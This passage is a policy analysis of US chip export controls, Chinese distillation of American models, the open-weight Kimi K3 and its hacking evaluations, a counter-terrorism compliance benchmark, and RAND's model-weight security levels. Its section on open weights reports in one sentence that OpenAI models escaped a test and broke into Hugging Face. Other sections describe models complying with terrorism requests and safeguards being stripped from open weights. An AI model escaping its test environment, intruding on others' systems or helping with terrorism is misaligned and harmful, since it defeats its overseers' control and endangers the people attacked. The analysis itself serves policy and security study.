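The first rule, of 7 October 2022, covered chips that were both very fast and able to exchange data very quickly with other chips. Its main target was frontier training, in which thousands of chips constantly share results. BIS also restricted sales of chipmaking machines, to keep China from making the chips itself. Nvidia responded by designing the H800 for Chinese customers. The H800 did AI calculations as fast as the banned H100 but exchanged data more slowly, which kept it within the rule. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

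In October 2023 BIS dropped the test of connection speed and judged chips mainly by their calculating power, which brought the H800 under the controls. It also extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries through which chips might reach China. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15 per cent of the H100's calculating power but plenty of fast memory, so it was poorly suited to training models but good at running finished ones. In December 2024 BIS restricted the sale to China of the memory that AI chips need, partly to hold back Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company whose Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative to Nvidia's.

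The Biden administration's last big measure, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and the weights of some models. After industry and allies protested, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

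The US government blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025, allowed them again in July, and in August agreed to let Nvidia sell the chip in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100, which the first rule had banned, and has more memory. Supporters of these sales hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Beijing was concerned that the sales could have that effect, and discouraged its companies from buying the H20.

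Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent access abroad to chips they were not allowed to import. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. According to BIS (2026), it is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing restrictions. Anyone who supplies advanced American chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo.

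BIS measures computing power in units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. The limit is 12 million, so

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

*GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 H100s, or 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s. The limit applies to each data centre, or to several together if their operator has linked them to work as one.

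A cluster of 750 H100s running for three months at 30 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP, by Denain and Wu's formula. Training Grok 4 took nearly 300 times as much. But a cluster just under the limit could do the computation needed to train DeepSeek's R1, a leading model in early 2025, in about seven months.

The November rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights, although the Commerce Department had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw two Claude models. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legality of past rentals are open to challenge.

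### Smuggled and rented chips

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China, because most of the cases that become public are failed attempts. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At roughly $30,000 each, that would be 33,000 chips in three months, about the same pace as the think tank's middle estimate.

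Prosecutors have caught only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at the same rough price. Workers in American warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up company. Trump said the same day that Nvidia could sell H200s to China.

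The November rule is also meant to close the smuggling routes. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned customers in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia asked its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries about a week before the rule took effect.

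Renting chips abroad was easier than smuggling them into China, and it may have mattered more to some of the best Chinese developers. Cornelißen cites a report by the news site The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing Moonshot's Kimi K3. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, describes allegations that Moonshot used export-controlled Nvidia hardware for the same model. Both accounts may refer to the same chips, since a company could use restricted hardware abroad without importing it.

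Moonshot has since scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. If such chips rent for $4 an hour, $150 million would rent about 4,300 of them for a year, 13 times the new limit. The company is now looking for capacity in Europe, where the rule also applies. The rule covers operators who put chips they already own to a new use. Moonshot could still rent a few hundred chips at each of many unconnected sites, but that would suit running a model much better than training one.

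### Copying American models

Distillation gets around chip controls differently, by reducing the computation a developer needs. Of the 16 million Claude exchanges that Anthropic complained about in February 2026, it attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that one kind of distillation takes about four billion tokens. To collect that many, MiniMax would have needed about 300 tokens from each exchange, and DeepSeek about 27,000. But the labs also used Claude to grade answers, and token counts can understate the value of those exchanges.

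Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic banned an account, another took its place. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to that model.

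The number of reported exchanges grew after February. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* reports that Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026, from over 3,500 accounts. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic linked another 23 million to Moonshot, and that OpenAI said users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that one distillation case involved its strongest class of models.

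Anthropic traced these exchanges through internet addresses, account data and shared payment methods, which are good evidence of who made the requests but not of how much the resulting models improved. Fortune (2026) reported a dispute over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that in July researchers objected that there was no evidence for the distillation claims about that model, and some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. Distillation and Moonshot's innovations could both have contributed to the model's performance.

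OpenAI and Anthropic have made their models harder to copy. Anthropic looks for the repetitive prompts and coordinated accounts typical of distillation and shares what it finds with other companies. It also checks accounts for students, security researchers and start-ups more carefully, because resellers often imitate them, and is working on ways to make answers less useful for training but no worse for customers. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that such safeguards had slowed the company's work, and that it had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models instead. Pakistan's agents likewise went to other suppliers when a European one turned them away. Safeguards at two companies may therefore achieve little unless every developer with a comparable model adopts them too.

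Anthropic argues that distillation makes chip controls more necessary, because large-scale copying also requires advanced chips. That is plausible for a campaign the size of Alibaba's, where the student model has to train on an enormous number of answers. It is less convincing for narrow abilities, which a 32-billion-parameter model can learn from a stronger one for a few thousand dollars. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in limiting its Chinese competitors, though that does not make its account wrong.

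### How far behind is China?

When the controls began, some experts thought American developers were at least three years ahead. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reports that the lead shrank to months, most notably with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, and then seemingly to weeks in July 2026, when Moonshot and Alibaba released new models. (Alibaba owns Chow's newspaper, the *South China Morning Post*.) In June 2026, GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model to rank in the world's top three on a major benchmark, according to *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model* (Shen, 2026).

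Other measures suggest a wider gap. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects several comparisons between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones. These partly reflect the gap between China and the United States, because most of the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese and the strongest closed models are American. However, they leave out any Chinese model whose developer has not released the weights.

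| When | What the estimate compares | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Chinese and American developers | Experts' judgement, as reported by Chow | 3 years or more |
| Since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models | Epoch AI's capabilities index | 7 months on average, never under 4 |
| October 2025 | Best open-weight and closed models | Epoch AI's capabilities index | About 3 months |
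| January to May 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models | Epoch AI's capabilities index | About 4 months |
| 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | CAISI's evaluation | About 8 months |
| July 2026 | Chinese and American models, after Kimi K3 | Analysts' judgement | Weeks |
| October 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models at hacking | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's index combines results from many tests into a single score. Researchers measure a model's lag by finding when a leading model first reached the same score. This is more systematic than asking analysts, but a developer can train a model to score highly on well-known tests, which makes the lag look shorter than it is in practice. The analysts' figure of "weeks" comes from *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026), which reported only that K3 could narrow the gap that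 far.

The date of a comparison also affects the answer. Suppose that a developer's new model is L months behind the frontier on the day it comes out, and that the developer releases one every I months. The lag grows by a month every month until the next release, so it averages

L + I/2

The measured lag of Chinese models behind American ones is shortest just after a Chinese release. In July 2026, two strong Chinese models were only days old, so a comparison made then was likely to show an unusually short lag. Public comparisons also leave out models that American companies have trained but not released, and including them would lengthen the measured lag.

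Even a perfect measurement of China's lag would not isolate the effect of chip controls. Chinese developers have less money. Z.ai, for example, spends a small fraction as much on research computing in a year as Anthropic spends on computing and infrastructure in a quarter. It also costs less to follow other developers' advances than to make them first, so a country under no restrictions might choose to stay a few months behind. But distillation, smuggling and the sales that Washington allowed shortened the lag, and there is no way to observe how long it would have been without them.

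### The delays of November 2026

In late November Reuters reported that several Chinese developers were behind schedule. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, that month. A Reuters source said the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later, and Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, in the meantime. Moonshot, which normally releases a major model about every six months, expected the interval to grow to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. That would delay Kimi K4 until around the middle of 2027.

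Doubling the time between Moonshot's model releases from six months to twelve would add three months to its average lag, if each new model were as close to the frontier at launch as before. The effect on China as a whole would be smaller if Alibaba or DeepSeek released a strong model in between.

Another figure given for the lag is nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, put it in a headline that blamed export controls and the distillation crackdown, among other things. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that in October researchers at DeepSeek estimated internally that their lag, then roughly three to six months, could reach nine if they lost all access to distillation. The figure is therefore a forecast about one company, made before the new chip rule, and it assumes a complete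 cut-off that has not happened. By CAISI's measure, a DeepSeek model was already eight months behind earlier in the year.

The delays are weak evidence about the November rule in particular. The rule had been in force for a week when Reuters published its report, so it can hardly explain why a model due that month was unfinished. One source partly blamed tougher safeguards against distillation, and large models are often late for ordinary technical reasons. All these accounts come from unnamed insiders. Whether GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 meet their revised release dates in 2027 will be better evidence.

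### Fewer chips now, more Chinese chips later

The best argument for the controls is that they restrict how many copies of a model China can run, even if Chinese companies still produce a few good models. A government that wants AI to search for software flaws, analyse intelligence and speed up research needs chips for every copy it runs. With an equally good model and a tenth of the chips, it can run about a tenth as many copies. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions to Kimi K3 in July 2026 because it lacked the computing power to serve them. American companies have also had to limit their customers' use, so a shortage alone does not prove that the controls caused it. But a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the computing capacity available inside China could not make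 up for what the company would lose abroad.

Chinese developers have said as much. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Liang had no obvious reason to flatter American policy, and he said this months before many people concluded from R1 that the controls had failed.

Critics reply that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent. Huang wants to sell chips there, but the controls do help Huawei. A Chinese developer with a reliable supply of Nvidia chips has little reason to rewrite its software for Huawei's, and without such customers Huawei would have less money and experience to improve its chips. Z.ai has now partly switched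 on a data centre that runs on Chinese chips, and Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training on their chips.

The speed of this substitution depends on the other half of the policy, the controls on chipmaking equipment. The head of BIS told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Huawei's chips are less powerful than H100s, but even 200,000 H100s would provide less than a seventh of the computing power of the largest known data centre. Huawei had also obtained about two million chip components from TSMC through an intermediary that hid the real customer. BIS responded with a rule that treats certain advanced chips as restricted AI chips unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. In November 2026, it reduced the number of ways manufacturers can do so.

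China would probably be building its own chip industry even without the controls. It made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal years before 2022, and its reluctance to let companies buy the H20 suggests that cheaper American chips would not have changed that goal. The controls may still have sped up its progress. If so, the United States has traded influence later, once Chinese factories can meet demand, for a larger lead in the next few years. That trade is reasonable if one expects the most dangerous AI to arrive soon, but poor if one thinks the competition will last for decades.

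### A longer lag, and for whom

China has built powerful AI despite the controls, and after four years it is unreasonable to expect the controls to prevent that. They succeed if China lags further behind than it otherwise would and has fewer chips to run its models on. By that standard they have probably had some success, mostly in limiting how many chips China has. Their effect on the gap between the best American and Chinese models is harder to see, because distillation and rented chips have offset some of it. If the November rule and the distillation crackdown both hold, they could add a few months to China's lag. Whether that outweighs the downsides depends on what American companies and the government do with the time, for example whether they use it to repair vulnerable software.

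None of this directly hinders a terrorist group or a criminal gang. Even if the eight GPUs in Toner's basement example were H100s, they would be only about one per cent of the limit in the November rule. That limit counts only the computing power that a data centre provides to companies from embargoed countries, so computing power that a gang rented through a shell company in Poland would not count towards it. BIS could not set the limit low enough to catch such a customer without requiring licences for the computers of ordinary universities and small firms.

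Chip controls can delay small groups only indirectly. If the controls delay GLM-5.5 by four months, and no one else publishes an equally capable model in the meantime, a ransomware gang will wait four months longer for that capability.

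## Kimi K3: a near-frontier Chinese model published for anyone to download

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, began offering its Kimi K3 model to customers on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. For those eleven days, Moonshot could have closed a suspicious account or withdrawn the model. Once the weights were public, anyone could download a copy and keep it.

K3 was among the best models in the world. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* puts it fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a little behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Moonshot said K3 still trailed the strongest closed models.

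The United States had not stopped a Chinese company from building K3, a near-frontier model, and China then let the company publish it. This made K3 available to criminals and armed groups that could never have trained a comparable model. Governments guard their enriched uranium from outsiders, but Chinese officials advertised K3. Two days after its launch, the Beijing Municipal Government celebrated the model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

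### What British and American testers found

CAISI (2026) and its British counterpart, AISI, published a joint assessment of K3's hacking skills four days before the weights came out. They used the version Moonshot was hosting, and the hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests.

One of these, ExploitBench, contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack, and it earns partial credit for milestones, which range from crashing the program to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Its true success rate may still be above zero, since a model with a 7 per cent chance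 of success on each flaw would fail on all 41 in about one run out of twenty.

The other test was AISI's simulated corporate network. It has about 20 machines, and an attacker must complete 32 steps in order, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven out of ten.

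An attacker can try repeatedly. If K3's true success rate were 10 per cent and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. But one success in ten attempts is too little evidence to estimate the rate precisely, and it could plausibly be below 1 per cent or above 40 per cent. Repeated failures might also set off alarms on a real network. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalise noisy behaviour, and contained a route that its designers had deliberately included. CAISI and AISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone has given it initial access and told it to attack.

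Intelligence services value reliable attacks on modern browsers, which K3 could not produce. A ransomware gang can look for a clinic or school with old software and nobody monitoring the network, conditions much closer to those in the test K3 passed once.

K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. For someone without special access, K3's disadvantage may therefore be smaller than the gap between 17 and 28.5 steps.

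### Who can run it

K3 is too large for a home computer. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's official description, gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters. According to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks AI hardware, Moonshot published them in a four-bit format, which takes half a byte per parameter:

2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10^12 bytes = 1,400 gigabytes

1,400 / 80 = 17.5

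A user therefore needs at least eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, such as Nvidia's H100, to hold the weights, plus more memory for the text the model is processing.

K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for each token it reads or writes. This greatly reduces calculation, but the next token may need different parameters, so all of them have to stay in memory. A top gaming card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so holding the file would take 44 cards.

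Renting is much easier. Data centres usually install these chips in servers of eight, so K3 would need three servers, or 24 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, renting them costs $48 an hour, or about $1,150 a day. Buying them at roughly $30,000 each would cost $720,000. A criminal group that has collected a few large ransoms could afford to buy the chips, and an individual with savings could rent them for a few days.

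Most people would not need to do either. Many companies run open-weight models on their own servers and charge by the token, so a person can try a very large model for a few dollars. These hosts can watch for misuse, as Moonshot could, but if one rejects a user, that user can go to another. Moonshot's licence also sets conditions on the use of K3. Law-abiding companies will respect them, but they won't stop an extortionist.

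### How soon a home computer will be enough

Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open-weight models that could run on a single gaming graphics card, costing less than $2,500 at the time, matched frontier models from six to twelve months earlier. For example, EXAONE 4.0, a 32-billion-parameter model that the Korean company LG released in July 2025, scored 74 per cent on a set of hard science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent in December 2024.

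If this lag still holds, and K3 was about four months behind the frontier when Moonshot published it, a model that fits on a gaming card would match K3 on public tests two to eight months after K3's release, between late September 2026 and late March 2027. It might match K3 only on those tests. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, and a model with a hundredth of the parameters has less room for obscure facts.

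The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI's estimate for open-weight models of any size. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest score on its capabilities index, then found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months. This method counts close scores as a match. If the open model must have the higher score, the gap is six months.

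The lag may be longer than six months, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers cannot study in advance. A 2026 comparison across 17 benchmarks found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. Some of that difference may come from badly configured hosts, which can lower a model's score, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosts.

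The sources also disagree on whether the gap is growing. Epoch AI's average gap is slightly longer for 2026 than for earlier years, but Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found the gap in hacking shrank in 2026. Both could be right, since Chinese developers have put a lot of effort into coding, and hacking draws on the same skills.

For a fixed capability, the lag is a one-time delay before open-weight models match it. By June 2026 customers were using Mythos 5, which Anthropic considers dangerous without safeguards in the hands of well-resourced attackers. If open-weight models catch up in biology after four to ten months, a downloadable equivalent would arrive between October 2026 and April 2027. Nobody has measured the lag in that field well, and it could be longer. Still, a lag of ten months rather than four would give anyone trying to extend DNA screening to more suppliers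 useful extra time.

### What models tell people who ask for help with terrorism

To be dangerous, a model must also comply with harmful requests. Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that helps technology companies deal with terrorist use of their services, tested whether models do in a pilot of its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026. It sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 answers. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 potential terrorist misuses of AI that the organisation had listed.

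Each test was a single written question with no follow-up. The testers sometimes stated an intention to cause harm, sometimes gave no purpose, and sometimes posed as researchers. To judge uplift, they compared each answer with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar amount of time.

About a third of the answers gave meaningful help beyond what the searches produced. The models fully refused 57 per cent of the requests and answered another 15 per cent after warning that the request was dangerous. They complied with 17 per cent of requests that announced a harmful aim, but with 42 per cent when the same requests came from a "researcher". They refused about 80 per cent of questions about explosives but answered roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection and planning operations with AI agents.

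Third parties had altered two of the open-weight models to stop them refusing requests, which open weights make possible. One altered model complied with 89 per cent of requests and the other with all of them.

Assuming every model answered the same number of questions, the two altered models produced only about a sixth of the pilot's answers that were not full refusals. Models with their safety training intact produced the rest. Closed models were not always more cautious than open ones. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked as the safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. But Anthropic can correct a weakness in Claude for every user at once, while people who have downloaded Falcon3 can keep the old version.

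Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a lower bound, because a real user would rephrase a question after a refusal. That is reasonable for how often the models comply, but it is less clear that the figures are a lower bound on the danger, since graders judged written answers and nobody tested whether a reader could act on them. In the Massachusetts laboratory trial, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices without it. The pilot also mixed large models with small ones that contain much less knowledge, so the average of one-third does not describe K3 or any other particular model.

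### What the law can still reach

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after a developer publishes a model's weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

Restricting the published file is a poor way to control who gets a model, and American export rules generally do not apply to technology that its owner has made freely available to the public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes how this exclusion left most open models outside the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. That rule's category for model weights, since repealed, covered only closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. An American company might therefore have needed a licence to send a model's weights to one customer in India, but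 not to publish them for anyone to download.

The hardware is easier to control than the file, at least for a model as large as K3. Someone has to own the 24 chips, and a government can require data centres to check who is renting them. It can also impose duties on companies that host open-weight models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes most export controls on AI, argues that the firms providing access are often in the best position to act against misuse. Such duties would help stop misuse by careless users and those who cannot afford their own servers. They would do much less about a group that owns its chips, or about smaller models that run at home.

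Governments can also penalise the developer. After Moonshot announced K3, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that sanctions and a place on the Entity List were possible. American suppliers need a licence to sell to the foreign organisations on that list. Listing Moonshot could make its next model harder to build and might deter other companies from publishing theirs, but it would not affect the copies of K3 that people already have. Criminal law can still deter people from misusing those copies, since hacking a hospital is illegal whatever software the hacker uses, but it does not take the model away from them.

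The American government could also examine models before their release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* objects that the current federal review leaves out open-weight models. It opposes banning them but argues that their developers should reduce foreseeable risks, as other companies must. This seems reasonable for American developers, but only the Chinese government can require Chinese developers to submit their models for a check before publication.

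### China's draft export rules

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of controlled exports. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that 14 would be prohibited from export. The other 26 would be restricted, meaning companies could still sell them abroad if they follow the rules. The prohibited technologies include the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or critical infrastructure. An ordinary commercial model like K3 does not obviously fit either description.

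AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would exempt technology already in the public domain and simplify licensing for new open-source exports. K3 would therefore be exempt, and in practice the rules could not restrict it anyway. The ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, and gave the example of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own.

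The rules would not cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface, even if the model contains restricted technology. They would cover deploying that model on servers abroad. The United States has done nearly the reverse. In June it used export controls against two hosted Claude models, but its rules do not restrict published weights. China's approach is better for keeping a capability from criminals, because the operator of a hosted model can still watch its users and cut them off. But this helps only if Beijing refuses some releases and Chinese operators block dangerous requests, which K3's safeguards did not do in the joint test.

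So far Beijing has let releases continue. Companies have had to register certain technology transfers since 16 October, while the ministry prepares the final rules. On 22 October an account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use overseas, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026). In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke interprets the government as making clear that it can shut off the supply, without doing so.

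### The case for publishing weights

Open-weight models can help defenders as well as attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public library of AI models. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes Hugging Face's investigation. The staff had to show real attack code to an AI model, but the safeguards on the leading closed models blocked the work because they could not tell an investigator from an intruder. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers. It helped them go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days, and no sensitive data left the company.

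AI companies could solve part of this problem by giving vetted defenders a version of their models without the usual restrictions. But a small hospital's only IT technician may not get through the vetting during an attack, and some organisations are not allowed to send their data to an outside firm.

Another argument for open-weight models is that they reduce dependence on closed ones. Just Security points out that many governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to rely entirely on expensive closed models. They can adapt an open-weight model to their own language and laws, and no foreign company can switch it off. If the United States stopped its companies from publishing open weights, these users would probably turn to Chinese models. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that an industry letter defending open weights had 77 signatories, including OpenAI and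 Google. Anthropic and Amazon had not signed. Many of the signatories would profit from open models, but the benefits are still real.

Some of these benefits don't require publishing the newest model immediately. A ministry that wants to translate documents can use last year's model, but a company defending against an AI-assisted attack may need something close to the frontier. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) argues that policymakers should stop treating fully open and fully closed as the only choices. A developer could, for example, give the weights to vetted defenders some months before releasing them to everyone else.

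Supporters of open weights can also argue that each release adds little. K3 completes an average of six more steps on the simulated network than GLM-5.2, which was already public, and scores eight percentage points higher on ExploitBench. If Moonshot had held K3 back, another company might have published a similar model a few months later. This is a good reason not to blame Moonshot for everything K3 can do, but it is a poor basis for policy. The same argument could be used to excuse every release, and many small increases in capability can still lead to a model that helps someone start an epidemic. A single developer can do little to stop this series of releases, but a government can stop it by setting one rule for Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai.

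### What would make China stop

Chinese companies publish weights largely because it wins them users. A product director at Z.ai said in November 2025 that the company had to be open to get people abroad to use its models. Publishing also helps companies that are short of chips, as Moonshot was in July, because foreign users can run the model on their own hardware.

These motives would weaken if Chinese companies gained the reputation and chips to sell access directly. Alibaba already offers some of its strongest models, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. American sanctions could discourage publishing by depriving Chinese developers of the foreign customers that openness attracts, or encourage it by leaving them so short of chips that they have no other way to reach those customers.

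The government's motives are also mixed. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) notes that President Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech on 17 July, the day after K3's launch, but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance these aims. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported earlier in July that policy analysts thought a policy change might be close. Officials also talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

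If China changes its approach, the most likely reason is fear for its own security. Chinese hospitals, banks and power companies also run vulnerable software, and criminals can use a Chinese model to attack them as easily as to attack anyone else. Uren doubts that a government so attached to control will tolerate powerful models with removable safeguards for long. A serious attack inside China with a Chinese open-weight model could quickly lead the government to restrict such models. A test showing that an unreleased model gives substantial help with a biological weapon could have the same effect, if officials believed the result. Military value would be a separate reason. If a model gave China an advantage over the United States, China would have reason to keep it from American laboratories as well as from terrorists.

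If China stopped releasing open-weight models, the supply of strong ones would shrink but not end. On Epoch AI's index, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an American open-weight model from August 2025, scored 140.8. Open models trailed closed ones by an average of 8 points in early 2026, and falling back on gpt-oss-120b would have more than doubled that gap. This probably overstates the effect, because American and European companies have released newer models and would have more reason to compete for the users Chinese companies left behind. K3 would also remain available to everyone who had kept a copy. The withheld Chinese models would be worth stealing, and keeping them from criminals would depend on how well the companies guarded the weights.

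## Stolen model weights: security that stops criminals but not states

A developer that does not publish its weights has to guard them, because a thief who copies the file gets the result of the whole training run. RAND, an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the thief then needs only enough chips to run the model and a description of its structure, which the weights may reveal. The developer may not notice the theft, because it still has the original file.

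Thieves may also want a company's research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen training method can improve every model its new owner builds, if that owner has the chips, data and engineers to use it. A rival state might therefore value the methods more than the weights, while a terrorist group could do little with the methods except sell them.

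### Five classes of attacker

RAND interviewed about thirty experts, including security staff at AI companies and government specialists. It divided attacks into five classes by the attackers' resources and matched each class with a security level (SL) that would probably stop it. The budget for each class covers one operation and excludes tools the attackers already have.

| Class of attack | People and time | Budget | Who can do it | Level needed |
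|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| Opportunistic professional | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| Organised crime and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies; also disgruntled employees, who have less money but better access | SL3 |
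| Standard state operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| Top-priority state operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion | The most capable states, a handful of times | SL5 |

The boundary between non-state actors and capable states therefore lies between SL3 and SL4. At SL3, a company sharply reduces the number of people and programs that can reach the weights, and protects them with two independent layers of security. Moving up to SL4 is expensive because it requires four layers and specialised hardware. SL5 requires eight layers and a network cut off from the outside world except to serve customers. RAND wrote that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably take help from national security agencies. Its experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 would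 be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Kimi K3's weights take up 1,400 gigabytes. Through a connection limited to one megabyte a second, copying them would take

1,400,000 megabytes / 1 megabyte per second = 1,400,000 seconds ≈ 16 days

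which gives a security team time to notice. Some experts considered such limits extremely useful, and others thought they would fail and would also get in the way of legitimate work. Text is compact, so one megabyte a second still allows roughly 250,000 tokens of answers, but researchers often need to move much larger files.

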